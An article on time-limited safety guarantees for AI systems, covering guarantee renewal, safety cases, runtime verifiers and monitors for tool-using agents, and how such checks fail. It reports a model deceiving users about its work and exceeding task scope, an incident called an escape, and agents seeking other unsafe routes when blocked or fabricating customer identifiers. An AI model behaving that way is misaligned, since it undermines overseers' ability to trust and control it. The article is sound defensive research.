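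If the agent had run under a one-day guarantee, a reviewer could have renewed it 55 times based on a clean record that was false from the start. Under the uniform prior, 55 clean days give a 50 percent chance of no failure in the next 55. One failure in the first 55 days lowers that chance to 25 percent, because each recorded failure multiplies it by another *t*/(*t* + *s*).

A reviewer can allow for late discoveries by counting only days far enough in the past for any harm to have been discovered. If discovery may take 55 days, only the first 35 days of a 90-day record with no known harm count. The operator also needs to search for harm, since victims could take much longer to notice it themselves. In the Medicare case, the victim learned of the breach from OpenAI.

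Reviewers may also approve renewals by habit. At five minutes each, the heated house's 1,812 renewals would take 151 hours to review, and if one in a thousand should be refused, the reviewer would need to refuse only about two all winter. Few people would still be reading closely by December. It is better to let software make the routine checks and send people only the unusual cases. The operator can also add deliberately faulty requests and count how many the reviewer catches.

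The problem gets worse when the reviewer wants the work to continue. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause an agent's long-running session and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alarm seems false. The user is well placed to understand the task but loses time with every pause, which gives them a reason to dismiss alarms.

After an update to the AI model, a simplex proof still holds, but the old version's clean record may no longer apply. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, was worse than the older model at staying within the scope of its tasks and more often deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release, as thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts. Approving the new model based on the old one's record would have been a mistake.

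Some of the old evidence may still count if there is good reason to think the change has not made things worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an automated vehicle moves to an area where adverse scenarios are less common. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the vehicle's developer can have 84.4 percent confidence in its reliability. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this to about 89.9 percent. Adding more scenarios from the old area would hardly raise it further, because the maximum depends on how confident the developer was beforehand, including about whether the new area is at least as safe as the old one.

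### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies can't yet prove their large models safe, so they renew a written argument called a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, but it still wanted a safety case to be clear and checkable, and ideally to bound the probability of catastrophe.

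A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps revising while the system runs. For this to be practical, each claim needs a list of the evidence and assumptions behind it. If the cart's scanner were updated, the operator would then know to recheck the claim about distances but not the one about brakes, and could repeat one test instead of the whole analysis.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so a training run could continue without a finished one. The guidelines did not cover deployment, but they included several parts of a renewal procedure, such as written dissents, approval by senior leaders and the ability to pause a run and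 return to an earlier version. Thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to the public. These reviews take place when a model moves to a new stage. A system with a time-limited guarantee would also need one after running in the same stage for long enough.

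OpenAI has one commitment with a time limit, which is to reassess at least every six months, under EU rules, whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Combining a fixed deadline with triggers for earlier review is sensible. But the commitment concerns the report, so a late reassessment would not by itself switch the model off, as it would under the proposal for limited deployment by Dalrymple and colleagues.

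So far, OpenAI has paused work after incidents, not because a deadline had passed. In August, OpenAI kept many Astra training and evaluation workloads paused until they met its new security requirements. After the September escape, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In both cases, the company set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

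On 30 November, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide rule that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed capability limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The rule would not require new evidence for an existing model whose surroundings had changed.

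## Applying the method to AI agents that use software tools

AI companies increasingly run their large models as agents, which act through software tools. Suppose a company lets a language-model agent buy its office furniture. The agent reads and edits files, emails suppliers and pays them from the company's account. An operator who wants a time-limited guarantee for the agent can follow the same steps as for the warehouse cart. Most of the steps are harder, although stopping the agent is often easier than stopping the cart.

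### What changes from the cart

The cart's world model needed a few facts about speeds, brakes and sensors. Nobody has equations that predict what a supplier will do after reading an email. The tools are easier to describe, since copying a file leaves two identical files and a bank transfer moves a stated sum. A verifier can therefore prove claims about events at the software's boundary, as Containment Verification does, but can prove very little about what people do next.

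Each of the cart's actions is only a speed and a direction. A language model writes text from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>250</sup> possible 50-token emails. The verifier has to group these emails by features it can check, such as the recipient and the attachments.

People were obstacles in the cart example, but the agent takes instructions from them and waits for their approval. It also reads messages from outsiders, who may be trying to mislead it. A sound model must allow for the agent proposing any action after reading an outsider's message.

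The cart needs a second to brake, whereas an agent can stop between any two actions, and a pause often does no harm. It therefore makes sense to count the agent's guarantee period in actions instead of seconds. But a payment takes effect at once, and the company may never get the money back. The verifier has to finish its check before the action begins, because a later alarm can only limit the damage.

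### A ten-step purchase

In this example with invented figures, the agent has to buy 20 chairs. Company policy allows at most £2,000 per payment and £4,000 for the whole purchase. The best quote is £3,800, but the supplier's terms add £300 for delivery.

| Step | What the verifier checks beforehand | If the agent stops just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request and the list of approved suppliers | The files are in the purchasing folder | No harm |
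| 2. Email three suppliers for quotes | The addresses are on the list, and the total risk of a data leak is still low enough | No harm, but nobody can recall the emails |
| 3. Save the quotes in a spreadsheet | The file is in the purchasing folder, and the old version remains | No harm |
| 4. Write an order based on the best quote | The supplier, quantity and price match the saved quote | No harm for 7 days, while the quote is valid |
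| 5. Ask a manager to approve the order | The message contains the order exactly as written | No harm for the rest of the 7 days |
| 6. Email the order to the supplier | The manager approved this order | No harm, because the company can still cancel for free |
| 7. Pay a deposit of £1,900 | Past payments, this one and everything still to pay total at most £4,000 | The company loses £1,900 unless somebody pays the balance within 14 days |
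| 8. Email the delivery address and a contact's phone number | The recipient is the supplier, and the total risk of a leak is still low enough | As after step 7 |
| 9. Pay the balance of £1,900, then £300 for delivery | As before step 7 | No harm, but the records are incomplete |
| 10. File the receipt and report the task as finished | The bank's records show the payments | No harm |

The verifier can check steps 1, 3 and 5 using only the proposed action and the current files. For steps 4 and 6, it also needs a reliable record of the quotes and the manager's approval. It needs a running total of the money paid to check the payments, and a running total of the risk that confidential data has leaked to check the emails in steps 2, 6 and 8.

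A check on single payments would approve all three, because each is under £2,000, although together they come to £4,100. A running total of past payments would approve the deposit and the balance, then refuse the £300 for delivery. The company would have paid in full for chairs that stay in the supplier's warehouse. The total therefore has to include everything the agent must still pay to finish, just as the rover's planner set aside energy for the way back. The verifier then refuses at step 7, while cancelling is free, but it needs the supplier's written total, including delivery, before the deposit is paid.

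If the bank's reply to a payment gets lost, the agent has no confirmation that the payment went through, and a second attempt might duplicate it. The verifier should count the money as spent until the bank's records show otherwise.

Up to step 6, the agent's backup plan is to do nothing, so the operator can end a guarantee period after any action. Once the agent has paid the deposit, doing nothing for 14 days costs £1,900. The operator should either have one period cover steps 7 to 9 or ensure that a named person can pay the balance in time. This is the same problem as the half-sewn artery, except that the person has two weeks to act instead of minutes.

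Step 10 follows a proposal by Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They want the software around an agent to block dangerous actions and to demand hard evidence before accepting a task as complete. Hard evidence is anything a program can check without trusting the agent's own account, such as a bank record. One of their examples is a requirement that a database change be reversible within ten minutes, which a program can test against a saved copy. Only 2 of the 12 public agent systems they examined documented a gate of this kind.

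### What researchers have verified so far

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. They searched six databases in late May 2026, and one reviewer screened the 71 records they found. In September, three authors repeated the search and independently screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed on 32, found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed, and judged three of its 38 studies to be out of scope. The review is therefore a useful but incomplete survey of the field.

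The verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. That would cover the chairs example but not a software project with several hundred actions. A tool named AgentProof can check a workflow of 5,000 steps in under a second, but only if somebody has laid out the whole workflow in advance, and most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

Runtime monitors can work with such an agent because they check each action when the agent proposes it. Dantas and colleagues consider monitors the most mature approach but find that their guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, since a monitor cannot check actions that the agent has not yet proposed. Black-box simplex also checked one new command at a time, but it checked a complete backup plan along with each one. A monitor that checks only whether an action breaks a rule could approve the deposit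 on the chairs without checking whether the company can afford the rest.

Somebody also has to translate the company's rules from English into a formal language. On a benchmark called Planetarium, language models turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for stating such problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations meant the same as the correct answer. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better, and results on planning problems may not carry over to purchasing policies. Still, a verifier will accept a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. Suppose a manager must approve each order before the agent pays. If the translation requires only that every paid order have an approval, an approval given the day after the payment would satisfy it.

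People can catch many of these errors. In a study of a different formal language, accuracy rose from 44.4 to 86.1 percent when users could clear up ambiguities. *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with enforcement during operation, reports that formalising the policies for each of three benchmarks took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated rules. That is little work for a policy that governs thousands of purchases, but a lot if every new task needs its own rules.

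Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine. They rated the evidence "Moderate" for two claims and "Very Low" for seven, including the translation figures. "Very Low" means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The ratings may still be too high, because the reviewers started every claim at "High", whereas GRADE starts observational studies at "Low".

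### Does blocking unsafe actions make a task safe?

The claim that the review considers most consequential is also rated "Very Low". It comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on τ-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow written procedures, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking.

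Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In the basic design, the model acted directly. A second design added a planner and a verifier that could reject an action and ask for a revision, and a third also gave the verifier the company's procedures. They ran every combination of model, task and design three times, for a total of 2,970 runs, and used a script to look for violations. The table compares the basic design with the third.

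| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, verifiers blocked 94.1 percent of the agent's proposed non-compliant actions. The review reports this figure alongside the safe success rate (SSR), the share of tasks completed safely, which was below 5 percent in most settings. It lists the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the table does not support that wording. The SSR was already close to zero without a verifier. With one, it stayed at zero in the first row and rose in the other three, but remained below 5 percent.

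The review attributes the gap to blocked agents looking for another unsafe route to their goal. The agents did take other unsafe routes, but they also took them without a verifier. In most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations, the agent supplied identifying details that it had not obtained from the customer or the records. The audit counted a search with made-up details as a violation, but the verifier was instructed to approve any search for a customer's record, because identification has to start with one. Much of the gap may therefore come from the verifier not having the audit's rule against made-up details.

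Sah and colleagues propose a simple program that rejects any identifier the agent did not retrieve earlier in the session. The purchasing agent needs a similar rule for bank details. An account number should come from the company's supplier list, never from an email or the model.

The agents also recovered badly from rejections, failing to find a safe alternative in nearly 85 percent of interventions. More attempts would hardly have helped, because when the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time. The experiment then let the third proposal through. No real payment system should do that, but it happened in only 28 runs, and counting those runs as failures would have changed the result of only one of them.

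Allowing more turns did not help much either. GPT-OSS-20B completed almost all its successful tasks within 10 turns of conversation. GLM-4-9B was slower, and without a verifier its completion rate on airline tasks rose from 14.7 percent after 10 turns to 28.7 percent after 30. In a separate experiment on the retail tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completions from 3.2 to 5.2 percent. Limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain, and safe completions stayed near zero. To set a guarantee period, an operator needs to know the chance of a violation after a given number of actions, which these experiments do not provide.

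Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra tokens needed for checking, which multiplied token use by 2 to 2.8. The review uses the same phrase for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks safely.

The results may not carry over to larger models, which may recover better. The verifier was also the same language model in another role, so it could not prove anything. According to the review, the Agent-C system got much better results with GPT-5 on retail and airline tasks. When GPT-5 is about to break a rule, Agent-C makes it generate a permitted action instead. Compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. The Agent-C study reports safe completions differently, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a verifier should offer the agent a permitted alternative.

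### Bounding the total risk of a leak

No detector of confidential data is perfect, so the risk from the purchasing agent's emails has to be tracked as a running total. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the chance that an agent has broken a policy. The bound holds however the errors of the agent's detectors are related.

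In the paper's example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and sends it to an outsider. A detector estimates a 90 percent chance that file A contains sensitive data and a 20 percent chance that file B does. The redaction tool fails 10 percent of the time. The message leaks data if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

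Suppose there are 100 such runs. The redaction fails in 10 of them, and in the worst case file A is sensitive in all 10. File B is sensitive in 20 runs, and in the worst case none of these are among the 10 where the redaction fails. Data then leaks in 30 of the 100 runs. If all the errors were independent, some of the failures would overlap, and the chance of a leak would be only 27.2 percent. A company that assumed independence and blocked messages with a risk of 30 percent or more would wrongly let this one through.

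As with the cart's two sensors, the error can be much larger when failures share a cause. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, multiplying the failure rates gives a 1 percent chance that both runs miss a name. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the chance may still be 10 percent.

The general method treats each fact, such as "file A is sensitive", as either true or false. It lists every combination of facts that the tools' rules allow and searches for the probabilities that make a leak most likely while matching the known error rates. The example has six facts, including those about the intermediate files, so it has 64 combinations. Twenty facts would give more than a million, too many to search before every action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 210 numbers for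 20 facts. They prove that this shortcut can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimate it.

The tests used 574 recorded sequences of agent actions from two benchmarks. On one benchmark, with a risk limit of 20 percent, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 percent of these actions. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, the detectors' error rates were random numbers, and the tests left out sequences with more than 12 starting facts and rules. The results show that the calculation works, but not how often a real agent would leak data.

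The method works least well on long runs. Suppose each email the purchasing agent sends outside the company has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking something. The table gives the chance of at least one leak under different assumptions about how the errors are related.

| Emails sent | Every error affects the same emails | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one purchase) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
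| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

If the company accepts a total risk of 1 percent, it can prove two purchases safe in this sense but not a third. As with the cart's risk budget, starting a new guarantee period does not reset the total. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the same effect: over a long run, the bound can climb to 100 percent even when each starting probability is tiny. Better detectors or evidence about how their errors are related would lengthen the period.

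Even the 0.1 percent figure needs evidence, which the operator can get by testing the detector on files with known contents and calculating an upper limit on its error rate. With no misses in 1,000 files, the limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.3 percent, so supporting 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 files without a miss. The result also holds only if attackers cannot make the detector fail more often and the description of what each tool does is correct. The second condition can fail if the agent writes its own programs, because it can create tools that nobody has described.

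### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

A rule that blocks a wrong payment acts at the last moment, when the agent may already have wasted days on a bad order. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, describes a monitor that tries to act earlier by learning where an agent's behaviour usually leads.

The monitor works as follows:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state.
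2. The software counts how often each state followed each other state in recordings of the agent. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of 16.85 percent.
3. It adds a small amount to the count of every possible change of state, so that a change missing from the recordings does not count as impossible.
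4. During operation, it calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

For the purchasing agent, suppose the recordings give these probabilities for what happens next (again invented):

| Current state | Unpaid order matches the approval | Unpaid order differs from it | Agent pays for the right order | Agent pays for the wrong order |
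|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid order matches the approval | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Unpaid order differs from it | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

Let *a* be the chance of never paying for a wrong order when the order currently matches, and *b* the same chance when it differs. Then

*a* = 0.6 + 0.3*a* + 0.1*b* and *b* = 0.5*a* + 0.3*b*

The solution is *a* = 95.5 percent and *b* = 68.2 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the monitor intervenes as soon as the order differs from the approved one, perhaps several steps before the payment. The agent can then correct the order while the quote is still valid.

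Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated driving and household tasks, not on payments or office software. In the driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In the household tests, having the monitor prompt the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent, and the agent still completed 80.4 percent as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted.

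With prompting, about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so this method alone would not be enough to protect a bank account. Dantas and colleagues suggest combining early warnings with firm blocks on the most serious violations. In the chair example, a warning could lead the agent to correct its order at step 6, and the fixed spending limit would still apply at step 7.

The probability of staying safe covers all future steps, but only according to the learned model. Wang and colleagues analyse how many recordings the model needs to come close to the agent's true behaviour. With 31 cases out of 184, the true probability could easily be from 12 to 23 percent, and the prediction combines many such estimates. It also assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings, so switching the agent to a new language model would require new recordings. The prediction depends just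 as much on which facts define the states. If they leave out the running total, the monitor can't distinguish an agent that has spent £100 from one that has spent £3,900.

### Contracts between parts of a plan

An assume-guarantee contract could join short, verified parts of a plan into a long one. For the chairs, the contracts might look like this:

| Steps | Assumed at the start | Guaranteed at the end |
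|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The supplier list is correct | The saved quotes come from listed suppliers, and the agent has spent nothing |
| 4 to 6 | The saved quotes come from listed suppliers, and the agent has spent nothing | A manager has approved the order, its full cost is at most £4,000, and the agent has spent nothing |
| 7 to 9 | A manager has approved the order, its full cost is at most £4,000, the agent has spent nothing, and the quote is still valid | The company has paid the full cost exactly once, to the listed account |

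A verifier could check each part separately. If the company changed how it collects quotes, only the first part would need a new proof. Splitting a long project would reduce the verifier's work much more, because the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. A verifier that can manage 30 actions might handle 300 if they were split into 15 parts of 20, but not as a single plan.

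Writing the contracts down also shows that steps 7 to 9 assume the quote is still valid, although nothing in steps 4 to 6 guarantees it. If the manager takes eight days to reply, the quote will have expired and the handover condition fails. The agent then has to ask for a new quote instead of paying the deposit.

Dantas and colleagues list this kind of composition as an open problem because agents make up their plans as they go. Suppose the supplier replies that the chairs are out of stock and offers a different model with a trade-in for the old ones. The agent may respond with a series of actions that nobody foresaw, so no contract covers them. If a language model writes one on the spot, it may make the same translation errors as on the Planetarium benchmark, and the proof would then connect the wrong conditions. Some conditions are also hard for a program to check, such as whether a manager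 who answers "fine, but get the grey ones" has approved the order.

Ng and colleagues state a rule for combining monitors that run side by side. It requires each monitor to watch different kinds of events. One monitor for files and another for payments would meet this condition. The rule does not solve the problem of joining parts that run one after another, which depends on the state each part leaves behind.

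The review also suggests verifying templates for common tasks in advance and then checking that each new plan fits one. The company's template could fix the three parts of the purchase and their contracts, and leave the agent free to choose suppliers, products and wording within them. If the chairs arrived broken and no template covered returns, the agent would have to stop and leave the complaint to a person.

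## Choosing the length of the period and judging whether it is useful

The number of actions each guarantee covers partly determines how often the purchasing agent has to stop and wait. If each guarantee covers three actions, the ten-step purchase needs four checks. A guarantee for the whole purchase needs only one check, but the verifier has to finish it before any supplier has replied. If each of the three suppliers might accept the request, refuse it or change the terms, that check has to allow for 27 combinations of replies, while a verifier that waits for the replies has to consider only the one that occurred.

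### What longer and shorter periods cost

A longer period means looser bounds, slower proofs and older assumptions, as described earlier. A shorter one needs more frequent checks, and the system has to stop whenever a check fails or comes late. It also gives the verifier less time to find the next proof. With a ten-minute period, for example, the verifier has at most ten minutes. If the verifier already needs the whole of each period, halving the period works only if the proof for the shorter period takes at most half as long to find.

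Ammann describes this trade-off too and thinks the right balance depends on the context. A simple model shows which facts about the context matter.

### A model of the trade-off

This model is only an illustration. An AI system stops for *r* minutes while the verifier checks the next period of *T* minutes. The check succeeds with probability e<sup>−*T*/τ</sup>, where τ is a number of minutes that is larger if the verifier's proofs tend to reach further. If the check fails, the system stays in its safe mode for those *T* minutes, and then the verifier tries again. Each cycle lasts *T* + *r* minutes, so the share of time the system spends working is

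*T*e<sup>−*T*/τ</sup> / (*T* + *r*)

Suppose a check takes one minute and τ is 100 minutes. With one-minute periods, nearly every check succeeds, but the system spends half its time waiting for them. With one-hour periods, it spends little time waiting, but 45 percent of the checks fail. The best period is about 9.5 minutes, which lets the system work 82 percent of the time.

For other values, the best period *T* satisfies *T*² + *rT* = *r*τ, which comes from setting the derivative of the formula to zero. If checks are quick compared with τ, the best *T* is close to √(*r*τ), so a check that takes four times as long roughly doubles the best period. With four-minute checks, the best period is 18 minutes, and the share of time spent working falls to 68 percent.

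The waiting time *r* should include all the time lost to a stop. If a laboratory oven cools down at every check and takes 30 minutes to heat up again, *r* is 31 minutes. The best period is then 42 minutes, and the oven does useful work only 38 percent of the time.

Running the next check during the current period is usually better, because the system then stops only if the check fails. The verifier starts from information that is *r* minutes old, so its proof must cover *T* + *r* minutes. The table compares the two arrangements, again with *r* = 1 and τ = 100.

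| Period | Time spent working if the system stops for each check | Time spent working if the check runs during the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 79% | 94% |
| 9.5 minutes | 82% | 90% |
| 20 minutes | 78% | 81% |
| 60 minutes | 54% | 54% |

With overlapping checks, the best period is the shortest one in which the verifier can finish. This is why the warehouse cart can renew its guarantee ten times a second. But if a check takes one minute, a one-minute period leaves no slack, so a single slow check would stop the system. A two-minute period is only one percentage point worse and gives the verifier twice as long to finish. Overlapping checks also use more computing, because at one-minute periods the verifier runs all the time, about ten times as much as at the best period without overlap.

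The result also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the verifier can try again at once and each attempt has a fresh chance of success, a failed check wastes one minute instead of a whole period. Without overlap, the best period is then 100 minutes, and the system works 97 percent of the time even though 63 percent of checks fail. Assuming a fresh chance each time is realistic if checks fail because somebody is standing near the cart, who may have moved a minute later. If they fail because the verifier's method is too imprecise, trying again gives the same result.

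An operator can estimate τ from the verifier's past approval rate. If the verifier approves 90 percent of ten-minute checks, τ is about 95 minutes, and the verifier should approve about 53 percent of one-hour checks. If it approves far fewer, the exponential formula is wrong for this system, as it would be for the heated house, where a proof starting from 14 °C always succeeds for periods of up to four hours and never for longer ones.

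The model measures only time spent working, but a longer period also gives an assumption more time to fail unnoticed. The operator should therefore first work out the longest period the assumptions justify, then look for the best period within that limit.

### Looking further ahead can permit more actions

The time between checks is different from how far ahead each check looks. A check that looks further ahead can approve more actions, because the backup controller has more time to reach a safe state.

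The cart's decision module looks 1.1 seconds ahead, long enough for one more command and a full stop from 2 m/s. With a look-ahead of only 0.6 seconds, the cart would have to be able to stop within half a second, so it could never drive faster than 1 m/s. With a longer look-ahead, a more powerful cart could drive faster, but it would need more clear space. The table uses the same braking, walking speed and number of people as before, and assumes the cart waits whenever it lacks the space to drive at its top speed.

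| Look-ahead | Top speed | Clear space needed | Time with enough space | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 1 m/s | 1.25 m | 95% | 0.95 m/s |
| 1.1 s | 2 m/s | 2.85 m | 77% | 1.55 m/s |
| 1.6 s | 3 m/s | 4.95 m | 46% | 1.39 m/s |
| 2.1 s | 4 m/s | 7.55 m | 17% | 0.67 m/s |

Extending the look-ahead from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds makes the cart about 60 percent faster on average. Extending it to 2.1 seconds would make the cart slower than at 0.6 seconds, because the cart would spend most of its time waiting for people to move away. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter has a similar limit, because the margins for error grow along the plan until they leave no room for the plan.

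Rules for twin-engine airliners show the benefit of a longer backup plan on a larger scale. These aircraft must stay close enough to an airport to reach it on one engine within a set time. In the 1980s, American regulators raised the limit from 60 minutes to 120 for approved aircraft, which let airlines fly them across the North Atlantic on more direct routes. Under the longer limit, crews could still check every few minutes that an airport was within reach.

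### Would short periods make the guarantees useless?

Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI would lose little of its usefulness even if trustworthy guarantees were possible only for short periods. Operators can renew the guarantee, and a backup controller can protect the system if renewal fails. Each application may be narrow, but Ammann expects the same tools to produce many of them. She now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, so she has a stake in whether short guarantees are considered useful.

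The model supports her view where checks are fast and stopping does little harm. With overlapping checks, the system works 98 percent of the time on one-minute guarantees. Her view is much weaker where stopping does serious harm, as with the half-sewn artery, or where harm appears long after the period ends.

Some of the applications she proposes don't need a guarantee period. For example, she suggests that an AI developer could prove to a rival or regulator, without revealing other secrets, that a computing cluster had used no more than an agreed amount of computing for a training run. Such a proof is about the past, so it cannot go out of date.

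Dickson doubts that anyone can obtain strong guarantees about the physical world, because the sciences that describe it lack complete rules. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that physicists have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers already have reliable design rules, such as those for computer chips. One critic replies that engineers work out such rules separately for each field, largely from measurements, and then build equipment stronger than the rules require in case they have missed something. Extra strength works well for a bridge, where it requires only some more steel, but the equivalent for an AI system that sends messages to people is to block most of the messages.

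Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using formal tools to extend current safety practice, and attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, but he thinks advocates claim too much. He says they discuss closed, well-understood domains, excluding natural language, when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that guarantees are important. He admits that these arguments often come from different people. He also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models of the world that are both sound and useful, and objects, as described earlier, that a true guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

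Another critic gives an example from software. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet, and they trigger a fault that nobody knows about. To prove in advance that the program will not trigger such a fault, a verifier would need a description of every other system the program might contact.

Only some of these objections depend on the length of the period.

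| Objection | Does a shorter period help? |
|---|---|
| The range of possible states grows until the proof fails | Yes |
| Assumptions go out of date | Yes, if somebody rechecks them at each renewal |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly | Partly, because errors have less time to grow |
| Biology and human behaviour have no complete set of rules | No |
| Nobody can define some harms mathematically, such as manipulative advice | No |
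| A permitted action may trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's software | No, because one action can be enough |
| Somebody else may run a dangerous system with no guarantee | No |

Ammann could therefore be right that short periods do little damage to the approach even if, as her critics argue, it will not work outside a few domains. They disagree mostly about world models and specifications.

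### Comparing five uses

Whether a short guarantee is worth having for a given use depends on whether harm appears within a practical effect period, whether the system can stop safely, and whether its work survives an interruption.

| Use | When harm appears | Is there a safe stop? | Does the work survive an interruption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and driving | Collisions within seconds or minutes | For a car, usually at the roadside; for an aircraft, only after landing | Yes, the journey can continue later |
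| Power grids | Overloads within seconds or minutes, shortages hours later | No, a simpler controller has to take over | No, because customers need power all the time |
| Laboratory work | Fires at once, contamination days or weeks later | It depends on the experiment | Often not |
| Long software projects | Deleted files at once, faults in the code sometimes years later | Yes, between most actions | Yes, if the agent has saved its work |
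| Advice to people | Often months later, and sometimes nobody notices | Yes, but nobody can undo advice that a person has followed | Usually |

Short guarantees suit flight and driving best, because the laws of motion are well understood and most of the harm a controller can cause happens soon after its mistake. Auto GCAS and the fail-safe trajectories for cars both check only seconds ahead.

A power grid needs checks that look ahead by different amounts. Suppose a district's batteries hold 40 MWh at 3 pm, and the district will need 30 MWh from them between 5 and 8 pm. An AI system with a one-hour guarantee that no cable will overload could sell all the stored energy by 4 pm without overloading a cable, and the district would run short at 5 pm. A check on the cables can look a few minutes ahead, but the handover condition has to require enough stored energy for the evening, so the verifier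 also needs an upper bound on demand up to 8 pm. The check on stored energy can be much simpler than the check on the cables because it only has to track the total amount.

In a laboratory, the best time to end a period is when the work can safely wait. Suppose a robot prepares samples in four hours, and a technician can freeze them after 50 or 170 minutes without damage. One-hour periods would end in the middle of a step, so a refused renewal would ruin the samples. Periods of 50, 120 and 70 minutes would avoid this, if the verifier can guarantee safety for two hours at a time. If it can guarantee only one hour, the laboratory has to change the procedure or accept losing some samples.

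Harm from the product of an experiment needs a different kind of protection, because a dangerous virus remains dangerous after the machine that made it has stopped. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose a gatekeeper that lets a synthesis machine make only DNA sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This rule needs no end date, like the rule that an agent may write only inside one folder. However, it relies on the board's judgement about each sequence, and it would slow down researchers who need a sequence that isn't on the list.

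A long software project is easy to interrupt, but its code can cause harm for as long as people run it. While the agent writes the code in an isolated environment, a short guarantee can cover the agent's file changes and network access. Before release, the operator needs evidence about the code itself, ideally a proof with no time limit. Ammann's thesis for the ARIA programme cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

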